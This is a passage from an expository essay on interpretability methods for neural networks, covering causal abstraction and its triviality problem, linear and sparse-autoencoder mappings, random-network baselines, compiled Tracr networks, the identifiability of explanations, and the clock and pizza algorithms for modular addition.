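- The trained network pushes some inputs very close together. In its third layer, the closest two inputs with the same results for both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart on average, while the closest two with different results were about 0.015 apart. Among the raw inputs, the figures were 0.085 and 0.16.

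The explanation is plausible and fits another observation in the paper. In the first half of training, this algorithm did score somewhat above chance, especially in the third layer, but the effect faded in the second half. The network seems to keep less usable information about the first object as it learns to compute only whether the pairs match.

But this also suggests that the reversible network's limited size, which restricted the possible translations, may have been useful by accident because it prevented a bad interpretation from passing. A difference of 0.0003 satisfies the theorem's second assumption, yet it may play no part in how the network reaches its answer. Scoring 99% on 1,000 memorised swaps doesn't show that the network stores the first object in any ordinary sense.

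Geiger and colleagues say that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the translations that the theorem guarantees exist. That is a fair description of the results for this algorithm, but the others reached nearly 100%.

### How a network that fails the task can score 100%

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, yet in the experiments, networks with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The two are consistent because they use different standards.

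The theorem is about perfect agreement, including on runs without any swap. On those runs, translating the activations and then translating them back leaves them unchanged, so a network that gives the wrong answer will still give it. No translation can therefore make such a network satisfy the full condition.

In the experiments, IIA measured only the model's outputs after a swap. Suppose the base and the source are different sentences. The translation turns each one's activations into new coordinates, and the swap creates a mixture that neither sentence would have produced. The translation can then turn that mixture into activations that lead to the right name, even if the model could never have produced that name on its own. This requires only that different sentences produce different activations in the layer and that each name has some setting of those activations that leads to it. A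 random network can meet both requirements.

In that case, the translation is probably doing the task. It is itself a neural network, and the researchers trained it on a million swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers. A perfect IIA on a random model therefore reflects the translation more than the model. A simple precaution is to compare the IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy. If the IIA is higher, the translation must be doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA was sometimes higher even with linear translations, and concluded that these too may have learned part of the task.

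### Names the translation has not seen

Sutter and colleagues emphasise that their theorem proves only that a translation exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the translation from a limited number of examples, or that a learned translation would work on new inputs. The translation in the proof is a giant look-up table, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. Building it requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every state the network can reach.

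However, the translations they trained did work on new sentences, and they say they can't yet fully explain why. This may be partly because the new sentences in the main experiments used names that also appeared in the training data. When they tested with entirely different names, no translation they tried could match the algorithm to the 410-million-weight model with random weights. For the fully trained model, the reversible network still scored 100%, and linear translations scored reasonably well.

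This is encouraging because the harder test separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not, without restricting the type of translation. But this is only one comparison, and telling a trained model from a random one is easier than telling two algorithms apart in the same trained model. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the researchers also measured IIA on new swaps, and the wrong algorithm still passed.

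### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. If they allow any translation, the test rules out almost nothing. Two analysts who agree on everything a network does could then attribute different algorithms to it, each using a translation that makes their own algorithm pass, and both interpretations would be assigned rather than discovered.

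If researchers restrict the translations instead, the test can rule algorithms out, but its result depends on an assumption about how networks encode information. Using single neurons assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Using linear translations assumes that variables correspond to directions, or sets of directions, in activation space. When the assumption is false, a correct interpretation can fail the test. For example, Róbert Csordás, Atticus Geiger and two others trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations and its position in the pattern's size, and a linear translation can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues, who cite this example, know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but this is weak evidence that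 none exists, because most researchers look only for linear encodings.

Researchers can't easily use the test to check the assumption, because the test relies on it. They could compare the results from different kinds of translation. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations did well only after the model had learned the task, while reversible networks did well throughout training. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally argue from this result that the model encodes the pattern of names linearly, though they are tempted to conclude that it does.

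An older method called probing had the same problem. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network uses, while a powerful one may learn to compute the variable on its own. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. Interventions were meant to avoid the problem by showing what a network actually uses, but the theorem proves that they have it too when the analyst can choose the translation freely.

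Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that the features they are studying are linear can restrict themselves to linear translations, and everyone else has to trade accuracy against complexity. But *Parasite Features* shows that rotations and other linear translations can also pick up spurious features. One of these was the direction that seemed to make verbs depend on gender, which a 45-degree rotation was enough to find.

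## Which mappings should count

If analysts may use any translation, nearly every algorithm that produces the same outputs as the network passes the causal abstraction test, so researchers have looked for ways to narrow the choice. They can require translations to be linear, sparse or simple, components to be ones the network uses, or interpretations to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Requiring a linear translation helps analysts discover what is there if networks do encode variables linearly, but it is just another choice by the analysts if they merely find linear translations easier to work with. A restriction is also of limited use if several rival interpretations satisfy it, or if it allows an interpretation of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

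### Linear mappings

The main argument for linear mappings is that every attention head and neuron begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so a single set of weights can pick out a variable that corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the variable is encoded non-linearly, later layers need extra steps to extract it. Geiger and colleagues note that neuroscientists reason in a similar way. When a linear formula can recover information from a brain area, they infer that other areas can probably read it too. This argument ties linearity to the network's design only loosely, because a network may not use information that is easy to extract, and if it has several layers left, it can also use information that isn't encoded linearly.

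The small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences stored them in a non-linear code. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that A and B are directions in activation space, and that the network scales the first, second and third symbols by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. It then stores the sequence A, B, A as A + 0.1B + 0.01A, or 1.01A + 0.1B. The first and third symbols lie on the same line, so swapping the value along that line changes both. To read the third symbol, one has to remove the largest term, then the next largest, and see what remains, so the researchers called these representations onions.

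Another apparent counterexample came from a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on moves from the board game Othello. They trained probes to classify each piece as black or white, and only a non-linear probe could recover the board from the model's activations. Neel Nanda and two colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it predicted whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The two descriptions are equivalent if you know whose turn it is. A linear test may therefore fail simply because the analyst chose the wrong variables.

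Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent some features in more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, are arranged in a circle. This counts against the idea that every variable has a single direction, but not against linear translations, because a rotation can assign two coordinates to a variable as easily as one.

Linear encodings may be common because of how networks learn. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly what happens in a small case, where objects differ in shape and colour. Take the average activations for red squares and subtract those for red circles. The result, *u*ᵣ, is the direction for shape among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives *u*_b. The cosine similarity of the two directions, α, is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. When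 α is 1, the difference between squares and circles has the same direction whatever the colour. In a two-layer network without any non-linear functions, and under some simplifying assumptions, training ends with

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the targets. If either is 0, α is 1, and if both are 0.25, α is 0.6. Linearity therefore depends on the data and the task. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep network on images of simple objects, α levelled off well below 1. They also proved that non-linear functions such as ReLU weaken the alignment in very wide networks.

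An analyst who uses only linear mappings is therefore assuming that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. This seems reasonable for many variables in language models. But the restriction doesn't guarantee a single interpretation, since the spurious gender direction in *Parasite Features* was also linear. It also doesn't reliably reject random networks, because linear searches have sometimes scored above chance on them.

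### Sparse features

A layer contains endlessly many directions, and linearity gives no reason to prefer some to others. Distributed alignment search looks for a variable that the analyst already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a long list of candidate directions without any such hypothesis. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations, *x*, from a few directions at a time:

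- *f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)
- *x̂* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

The first line, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, called latents. The function σ sets most of them to 0 for any given input. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*). The first term is the reconstruction error, and *S* penalises using too many latents or making them too large. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest latents.

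Researchers prefer sparse descriptions because any piece of text involves only a few of the things a model knows about. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while SAE latents are often easier to describe. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually list all of a network's true features.

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found a single list of features in a network, training an SAE twice should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 latents. A standard algorithm paired the latents of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder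 weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of their latents.

Some of the latents without counterparts were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could quite accurately recognise the texts that activated it. Its nearest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

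The amount of overlap depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller SAEs, longer training and an older design that penalises the total size of the latents. Earlier studies using that design had found that over 90% of latents were shared in GPT-2. Stability alone isn't enough reason to choose a method, because a method's own biases can make it return the same features every time, whether or not the network uses them.

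A feature may be real even if some SAEs miss it. If one SAE has a latent for Supreme Court citations and another doesn't, they don't contradict each other, because the direction exists in activation space either way and anyone can intervene on it to see what it does. The fact that the random seed affects which directions an SAE learns is a serious objection to saying that an SAE has found *the* features of a network, but a much weaker objection to a tested claim about a particular direction.

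The size of the SAE, which the analyst chooses deliberately, also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others increased it because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form.

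Sparsity explains some of these differences. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and would use only one. The second description is sparser, so training favours it, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. When the researchers trained a further SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one, many latents split into components. A latent for Einstein, for example, had components for scientists, Germany and famous people.

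The sparsity penalty therefore partly reflects a preference about descriptions, and it can favour a description that divides features differently from the network itself. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several. The choice of description matters when interpreting a whole algorithm, because "represents a blue square" and "represents blue and represents a square" suggest different variables for the steps that follow.

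SAEs also find interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. In many settings, latents from trained and random models scored about equally well, especially in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every token new random input activations each time it appeared, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything.

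This is probably because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input *x* is a sparse mixture of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are 0. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is a mixture of different directions with the same sparse *z*. Words in a text are sparse in this sense, since each one is usually absent. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random non-linear layers can make activations look sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

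The features from random models tended to be simple. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" whether it referred to people, training equipment or shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract than a word, but this didn't happen in random models. Checking what the features respond to could therefore distinguish trained models from random ones when the usual interpretability score could not.

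### Simplicity and who does the computing

A common objection to the claim that a wall runs WordStar is that the person decoding the wall would be doing all the computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed this objection in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way of reading the water's movements. To get a move from the waterfall, someone would have to convert the board position into a state of the waterfall and convert a later state back into a move. If these conversions are as hard as working out the move from scratch, the waterfall contributes nothing. Aaronson suggests that such a claim has content only if the conversions can be done by a method too weak to play chess by itself.

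The preference for simple mappings concerns how much of the computing the system itself does, so it is more than a matter of taste. It gives a good reason to dismiss the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on random language models, where the mapping was probably doing the task.

The idea is harder to apply to *M*\*, the circuit that appears to implement the three-gate algorithm after a translation. The translation needs only one XNOR gate, but that is a third as many gates as the algorithm itself has. A limit on the mapping's complexity therefore has to be relative to the algorithm's, and there is no obvious fraction to choose. Aaronson's standard also wasn't meant for choosing between two algorithms of similar difficulty that a network could be using to solve the same task.

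In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks as one way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network or the probe's own memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The network can't have encoded these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear and multi-layer probes were about equally good at identifying parts of speech, but multi-layer probes were much better at memorising random labels, so their success at identifying parts of speech was weaker evidence about the network.

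In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring description length, the number of bits one person needs to send the correct labels to another when both have the activations. The message can be short if a simple rule recovers the labels from the activations, but otherwise it must contain a complicated rule or a long list of exceptions. In one version, the sender trains a probe on a small part of the data, uses it to encode the next part, then trains it again on both, so a probe that needs many examples produces a long message. Voita and Titov found that this measure distinguished trained networks from random ones, and real labels from random ones, in cases where accuracy was similar.

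Both methods could also help test translations. An analyst could invent an algorithm whose inner variables take random values for each input, then check whether a translation matches the network to it as well as to the favoured algorithm. If it does, the favoured algorithm's high score is weak evidence that the network implements it. The comparison would still depend on which family of translations the analyst allowed, just as description length depends on the kind of probe used.

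Simple algorithms may be better guesses about networks, as well as easier for people to understand. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that both people and neural networks tend to generalise in ways that fit short descriptions of the data, and that some networks memorise their training examples before replacing the memorised answers with a general method. If training tends to produce compact solutions, an analyst who prefers them will be right more often. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where two equally minimal explanations mirror each other, so a preference for simplicity could not decide between them.

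### Dormant pathways

A linear, simple mapping can still describe a route through the network that plays no part in its ordinary behavior. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda drew attention to this in 2023 with a very small network. It has an input *x* and three hidden neurons:

- *h*₁ = *x*
- *h*₂ = 0
- *h*₃ = *x*
- Output: *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network copies its input *x* to its output through *h*₃ alone. The first neuron also holds *x*, but it is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

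Now suppose that an analyst describes the first two neurons by their sum and their difference, and swaps the sum. This is a linear translation and a perfectly ordinary interchange intervention. With an input of 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the sum changes from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, which puts *h*₁ at 3 and *h*₂ at 2:

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
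| Base, *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to exactly what it would be for the source, and the same happens for any other pair of inputs. The analyst would conclude that the sum holds the value of *x* that the network uses, although the neuron that carries that value never changed. The gender neuron in *Parasite Features* works the same way.

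Makelov and his colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They suggested removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only *h*₂, which is 0 in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. They reported that language models also have directions like this, including one in GPT-2 small that seemed to control the name task.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and accept. If so, a researcher who uses the test to detect illusions will sometimes reject good explanations. They also blamed the illusions found in real models on how Makelov and his colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions, rather than on interventions of this kind in general.

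Each side seems to be partly right. A method that rejects acceptable explanations needs more work, and a variable spread across many neurons may well have some parts that later layers ignore. But the small network example doesn't depend on how anyone trained a direction. It shows that an intervention can perfectly control a network by a route the network never uses. Intervening on the sum is a good way to change the output, but the sum is a wrong account of how the network gets from *x* to *y*.

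Whether a neuron ever varies on ordinary inputs is a fact about the network, so requiring actual use is not just the analyst's preference. A strict version of this requirement would allow only swaps that produce activations some input could have produced. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task would pass because its first two neurons depend only on the first pair of objects and the other two only on the second pair, so any mixture of two runs is what the network would compute for a mixture of the two inputs. The sum in the small network would fail because no input sets *h*₂ to 2. The construction that proves the triviality theorem would probably fail too, since it relies on combinations that no input produces.

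The strict version also rules out many useful experiments. In an algorithm where one step depends on another, researchers often want to change the second while leaving the first alone, which creates a combination that can't arise naturally. To do this, they would have to allow some departure from ordinary activations and decide how much. The requirement doesn't reliably exclude random networks either. A random network does carry information about its input from one layer to the next, so an interpretation limited to that claim could pass, and would be correct.

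### Mappings that predict new behavior

Geiger and colleagues prefer to leave all of these restrictions out of the definition of implementation. They count a match as implementation however contrived the translation, as with *M*\*. They even suggest reading the triviality theorem as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm that solves its task, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

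Their reason is that people almost never want to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers see a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest, and they may also want to know how it will behave after further training. Tasks such as summarising a text also have no complete definition, so no list of examples could cover them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she uses the algorithm with two comparisons, she should also manage the task with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, she may have been representing "the same expression" rather than "the same". A look-up table that lists her inner states for every combination of shapes and faces could fit everything she has done so far but would predict nothing about arrows.

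An interpretation can make such predictions only if the system itself represents new inputs with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely when a mapping uses parts or combinations that don't fit how the system works. They see this as one possible reason to prefer linear mappings, but they expect researchers to need other kinds too, perhaps different ones for brains and artificial networks.

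Their evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who tried to predict whether language models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task correctly. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two limits may not be able to do the same in Turkish lira. The researchers used linear translations to find where a model held the important variables. They then checked whether the model also used those variables on the new prompts, or used the variables' values to predict whether the answer would be right. On unfamiliar prompts, this predicted correctness better than methods that used activations without considering their causal role.

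This is good evidence that an interpretation can capture something beyond the examples used to find it. It doesn't show that only linear mappings can do so, because the researchers didn't use other kinds. Predicting that a model will answer correctly also doesn't confirm each step of an algorithm. A model might recognise a lira price as a familiar kind of input without comparing it to the limits the way the algorithm does.

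A prediction test is more informative when the new inputs differ more from the original ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a wrong algorithm passed on new swaps of the same kind, but a random network failed on unfamiliar names. Analysts partly control how hard the test is by choosing the inputs, but they don't control whether the prediction comes true, so this requirement depends less on preference than sparsity or simplicity does. More than one interpretation may still pass, because two algorithms can make the same predictions.

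If almost every algorithm that gives the right answers counts as implemented, finding that a network implements a particular one is not much of a discovery. The discovery is that this algorithm, under a particular mapping, correctly predicts what the network does in cases that nobody used to choose the algorithm or the mapping.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

Whatever restrictions researchers choose, they can test a method by applying it to a network they know contains nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

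The paper proposes using random networks as a null hypothesis. Researchers calculate some score, *T*, for their interpretation of the trained network. They then make *B* copies with random weights, apply the same method to each, and count how many score at least as high. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small value means that random networks seldom do as well.

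Comparing a trained network with random copies of it can change the conclusion considerably. In one experiment, linear probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The random copies kept the trained model's input layer, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer. Trained layers did better than random ones by a small but reliable amount.

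A result can be true even if it doesn't beat the random networks. The other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the tokens, and random layers don't destroy it. The comparison measures how much information training added. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, or rotate its activations at random, to test different null hypotheses.

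*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction a low bar. The correction can show that a method's finding was already present before training, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and fail on random ones.

### Networks compiled from known programs

The opposite kind of control is a network whose algorithm is known in advance. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and neurons can do.

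One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. It first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the first step into a layer of neurons and the second into an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far. Tracr reserves separate coordinates in the residual stream for each variable, so researchers know exactly where the marks and the fractions are.

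A compiled network has what Olah said trained networks lack, a source program. Researchers can therefore tell when an interpretability method gives them a different program or places the variables in the wrong part of the network. By Preston's standard, the question of what the network computes even has an objective answer, because its designers assigned the variables. The theorem may still provide translations that match the network to rival algorithms, and Geiger and colleagues' definition would then count those as implemented too. But the compiler built the later layers to read particular coordinates, and a good method ought to find the variables there.

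Compiled networks are better for catching bad methods than for deciding which restrictions suit trained networks. Tracr gives every variable its own directions, which favors linear methods, so their success on its networks doesn't show that training produces the same arrangement. Lindner and colleagues made the networks somewhat more realistic by compressing them so that variables had to share space. The networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a chosen algorithm are closer to ordinary ones because their weights come from training. But there too, the researchers decided in advance what the variables should be.

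## When several algorithms fit the same network

Unless researchers built a known algorithm into a network, they can only check which algorithms fit it, and more than one might. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues measured how often this happens, using the statistical concept of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. For example, individual incomes are not identifiable from a survey that records only each couple's total income, no matter how much data it collects. An explanation of a network is identifiable if exactly one candidate meets a fixed set of criteria.

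When two descriptions of a network both meet the criteria, they can differ in three ways:

- They may be rival algorithms, which reach the same answers by different steps.
- They may place the same algorithm in different locations, with different neurons holding its variables.
- They may describe one process at different levels of detail.

Méloux and colleagues count rival algorithms and rival locations as conflicts, because each implies a different route from input to output. A difference in level, such as that between the three-step and 26-head accounts of GPT-2 small, is not a conflict. Rival locations seem a milder conflict than rival algorithms, because a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, so that both layers hold it. Two accounts that place the value in different layers contradict each other only if each gives its layer as the only location.

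### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, so they could examine every possible circuit in it.

Many researchers find the responsible part of a network first and interpret it afterwards. To imitate them, Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the rest still gave the right answers. There were 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A gate fits a neuron if some cut-off divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's outputs, given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. The average circuit had 535.8 complete sets of gates that fitted,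 which makes 45,543 interpretations in all. This is an undercount, because it leaves out gates that several neurons compute together. (It also ignores interpretations that merely swap 0 and 1.)

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, searching all groups of neurons for places that could hold the gates' values. They kept only mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) and dropped any that were just a narrower version of another. That left 159 mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

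The 45,543 gate interpretations are weaker evidence of a problem than the 159 mappings. Méloux and colleagues fitted the gates to activations from ordinary runs, without interventions, and an example from their appendix shows how much this matters. In another network trained on XOR, one circuit had 24 interpretations. These fall into six groups of four, and the members of a group use the same cut-offs, so they agree on the value of every neuron for every input. In one group, they disagree only about how the output depends on two neurons, which I will call *U* and *V*:

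| Rule for the output | *U* = 0, *V* = 1 | *U* = 1, *V* = 0 | Both 0 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not *U* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *V* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *V* and not *U* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *V* or not *U* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, *U* and *V* always have opposite values, so the cases in the last two columns never arise. A researcher could create them by taking *U*'s activation from one input and *V*'s from another. The results would rule out at least three of the four rules. These interpretations are therefore not assigned under the test of possible evidence, because this experiment would distinguish them, even though nobody ran it.

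The six groups differ in where they place the cut-offs. For example, one neuron in the first layer has at least three levels of activation, depending on whether the input contains zero, one or two 1s. With one cut-off the neuron looks like a gate for "not both", and with another like a gate for "neither". Both readings are correct but incomplete. The analyst has to choose between them only because they describe a neuron with three levels as a gate with two, and a description with three values could replace both.

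The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test. But the test was not very demanding, since XOR has only four possible inputs and so there are just 16 ways to choose a base and a source for each variable. Méloux and colleagues define IIA one variable at a time, so swapping two variables together might rule out some of the mappings. Others may track the same value as it moves through the layers. The test did reject most of the algorithms in the appendix's network, where only four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues listed had a perfect mapping.

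The number of interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they examined only the sparser circuits. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one gate interpretation.

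Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of interpretations fell as the number of gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, and after that it didn't change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected the number to fall, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

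Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one perfect circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can persist in a network trained on real images, but the part they searched was tiny, and they counted circuits rather than algorithms.

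The experiments show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. They are much weaker evidence about how many explanations a language model has, because a task with four inputs gives a wrong algorithm very few chances to fail.

### Pathways that each suffice

One reason 85 circuits can all work is that a network may have more than one way to reach its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the philosophical term overdetermination for cases where several causal pathways could each produce the behavior alone. If two nails hold up a picture and either would be enough, someone who removes one and sees the picture stay up might wrongly conclude that the nail was doing nothing.

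Researchers who remove parts of a network can make the same mistake, because other parts may take over the removed parts' function, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which several explanations fit because the data are too limited. For example, a list of correct answers underspecifies the procedure that produced them. Restricting which explanations are admissible helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions.

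Two pathways are simple to test by removing each one separately and then both together. If the behavior stops only when both are removed, either pathway is enough to produce it, which is a fact about the network and not an analyst's choice. Two researchers who each found one of the pathways would both have found part of the mechanism, but they would be mistaken to call their pathway "the circuit", as many papers do. Méloux and colleagues list examples, including the paper by Wang and colleagues.

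Nobody can test every combination of components in a large network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible sets. Removing components also can't show whether a pathway contributes when the network is intact, because one head might add nothing until another is removed. To find out, one would have to measure what each head adds to the residual stream on an ordinary run.

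### The clock and the pizza

Networks that learn modular addition are a better test of rival algorithms than XOR, because the task has thousands of inputs and researchers have proposed detailed accounts of how networks do it. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and four colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named its algorithm the clock and described a rival. Its experiments used the 59 numbers from 0 to 58.

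The clock algorithm works as follows:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number.
2. Add the two angles with the identities cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*, which equals cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible score.

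On a single circle, the two numbers next to the right answer score 0.994, so a small error could change the result. Networks therefore use several circles, each with a different *k*. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight.

The second step requires the network to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues wondered what a network would do without this ability. They trained a transformer whose attention was constant, so that it gave every position the same weight whatever the input, and found evidence of a different algorithm:

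1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. It equals cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).
3. Work out which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on.
4. Give each possible answer *c* the score |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This works because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 0 + 1, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 all equal 1. If we measure angles from 0, the midpoints of the first two pairs lie at 15 degrees, at distances of 0.97 and 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. The lines divide the disc into slices, which gave the pizza algorithm its name.

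A network can find the right line without multiplying. Since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, we have

|cos *wa* + cos *wb*|/2 − |sin *wa* + sin *wb*|/2 ≈ |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b*).

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the corresponding sine, and the two results are enough to score every answer. Neurons can easily compute absolute values because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

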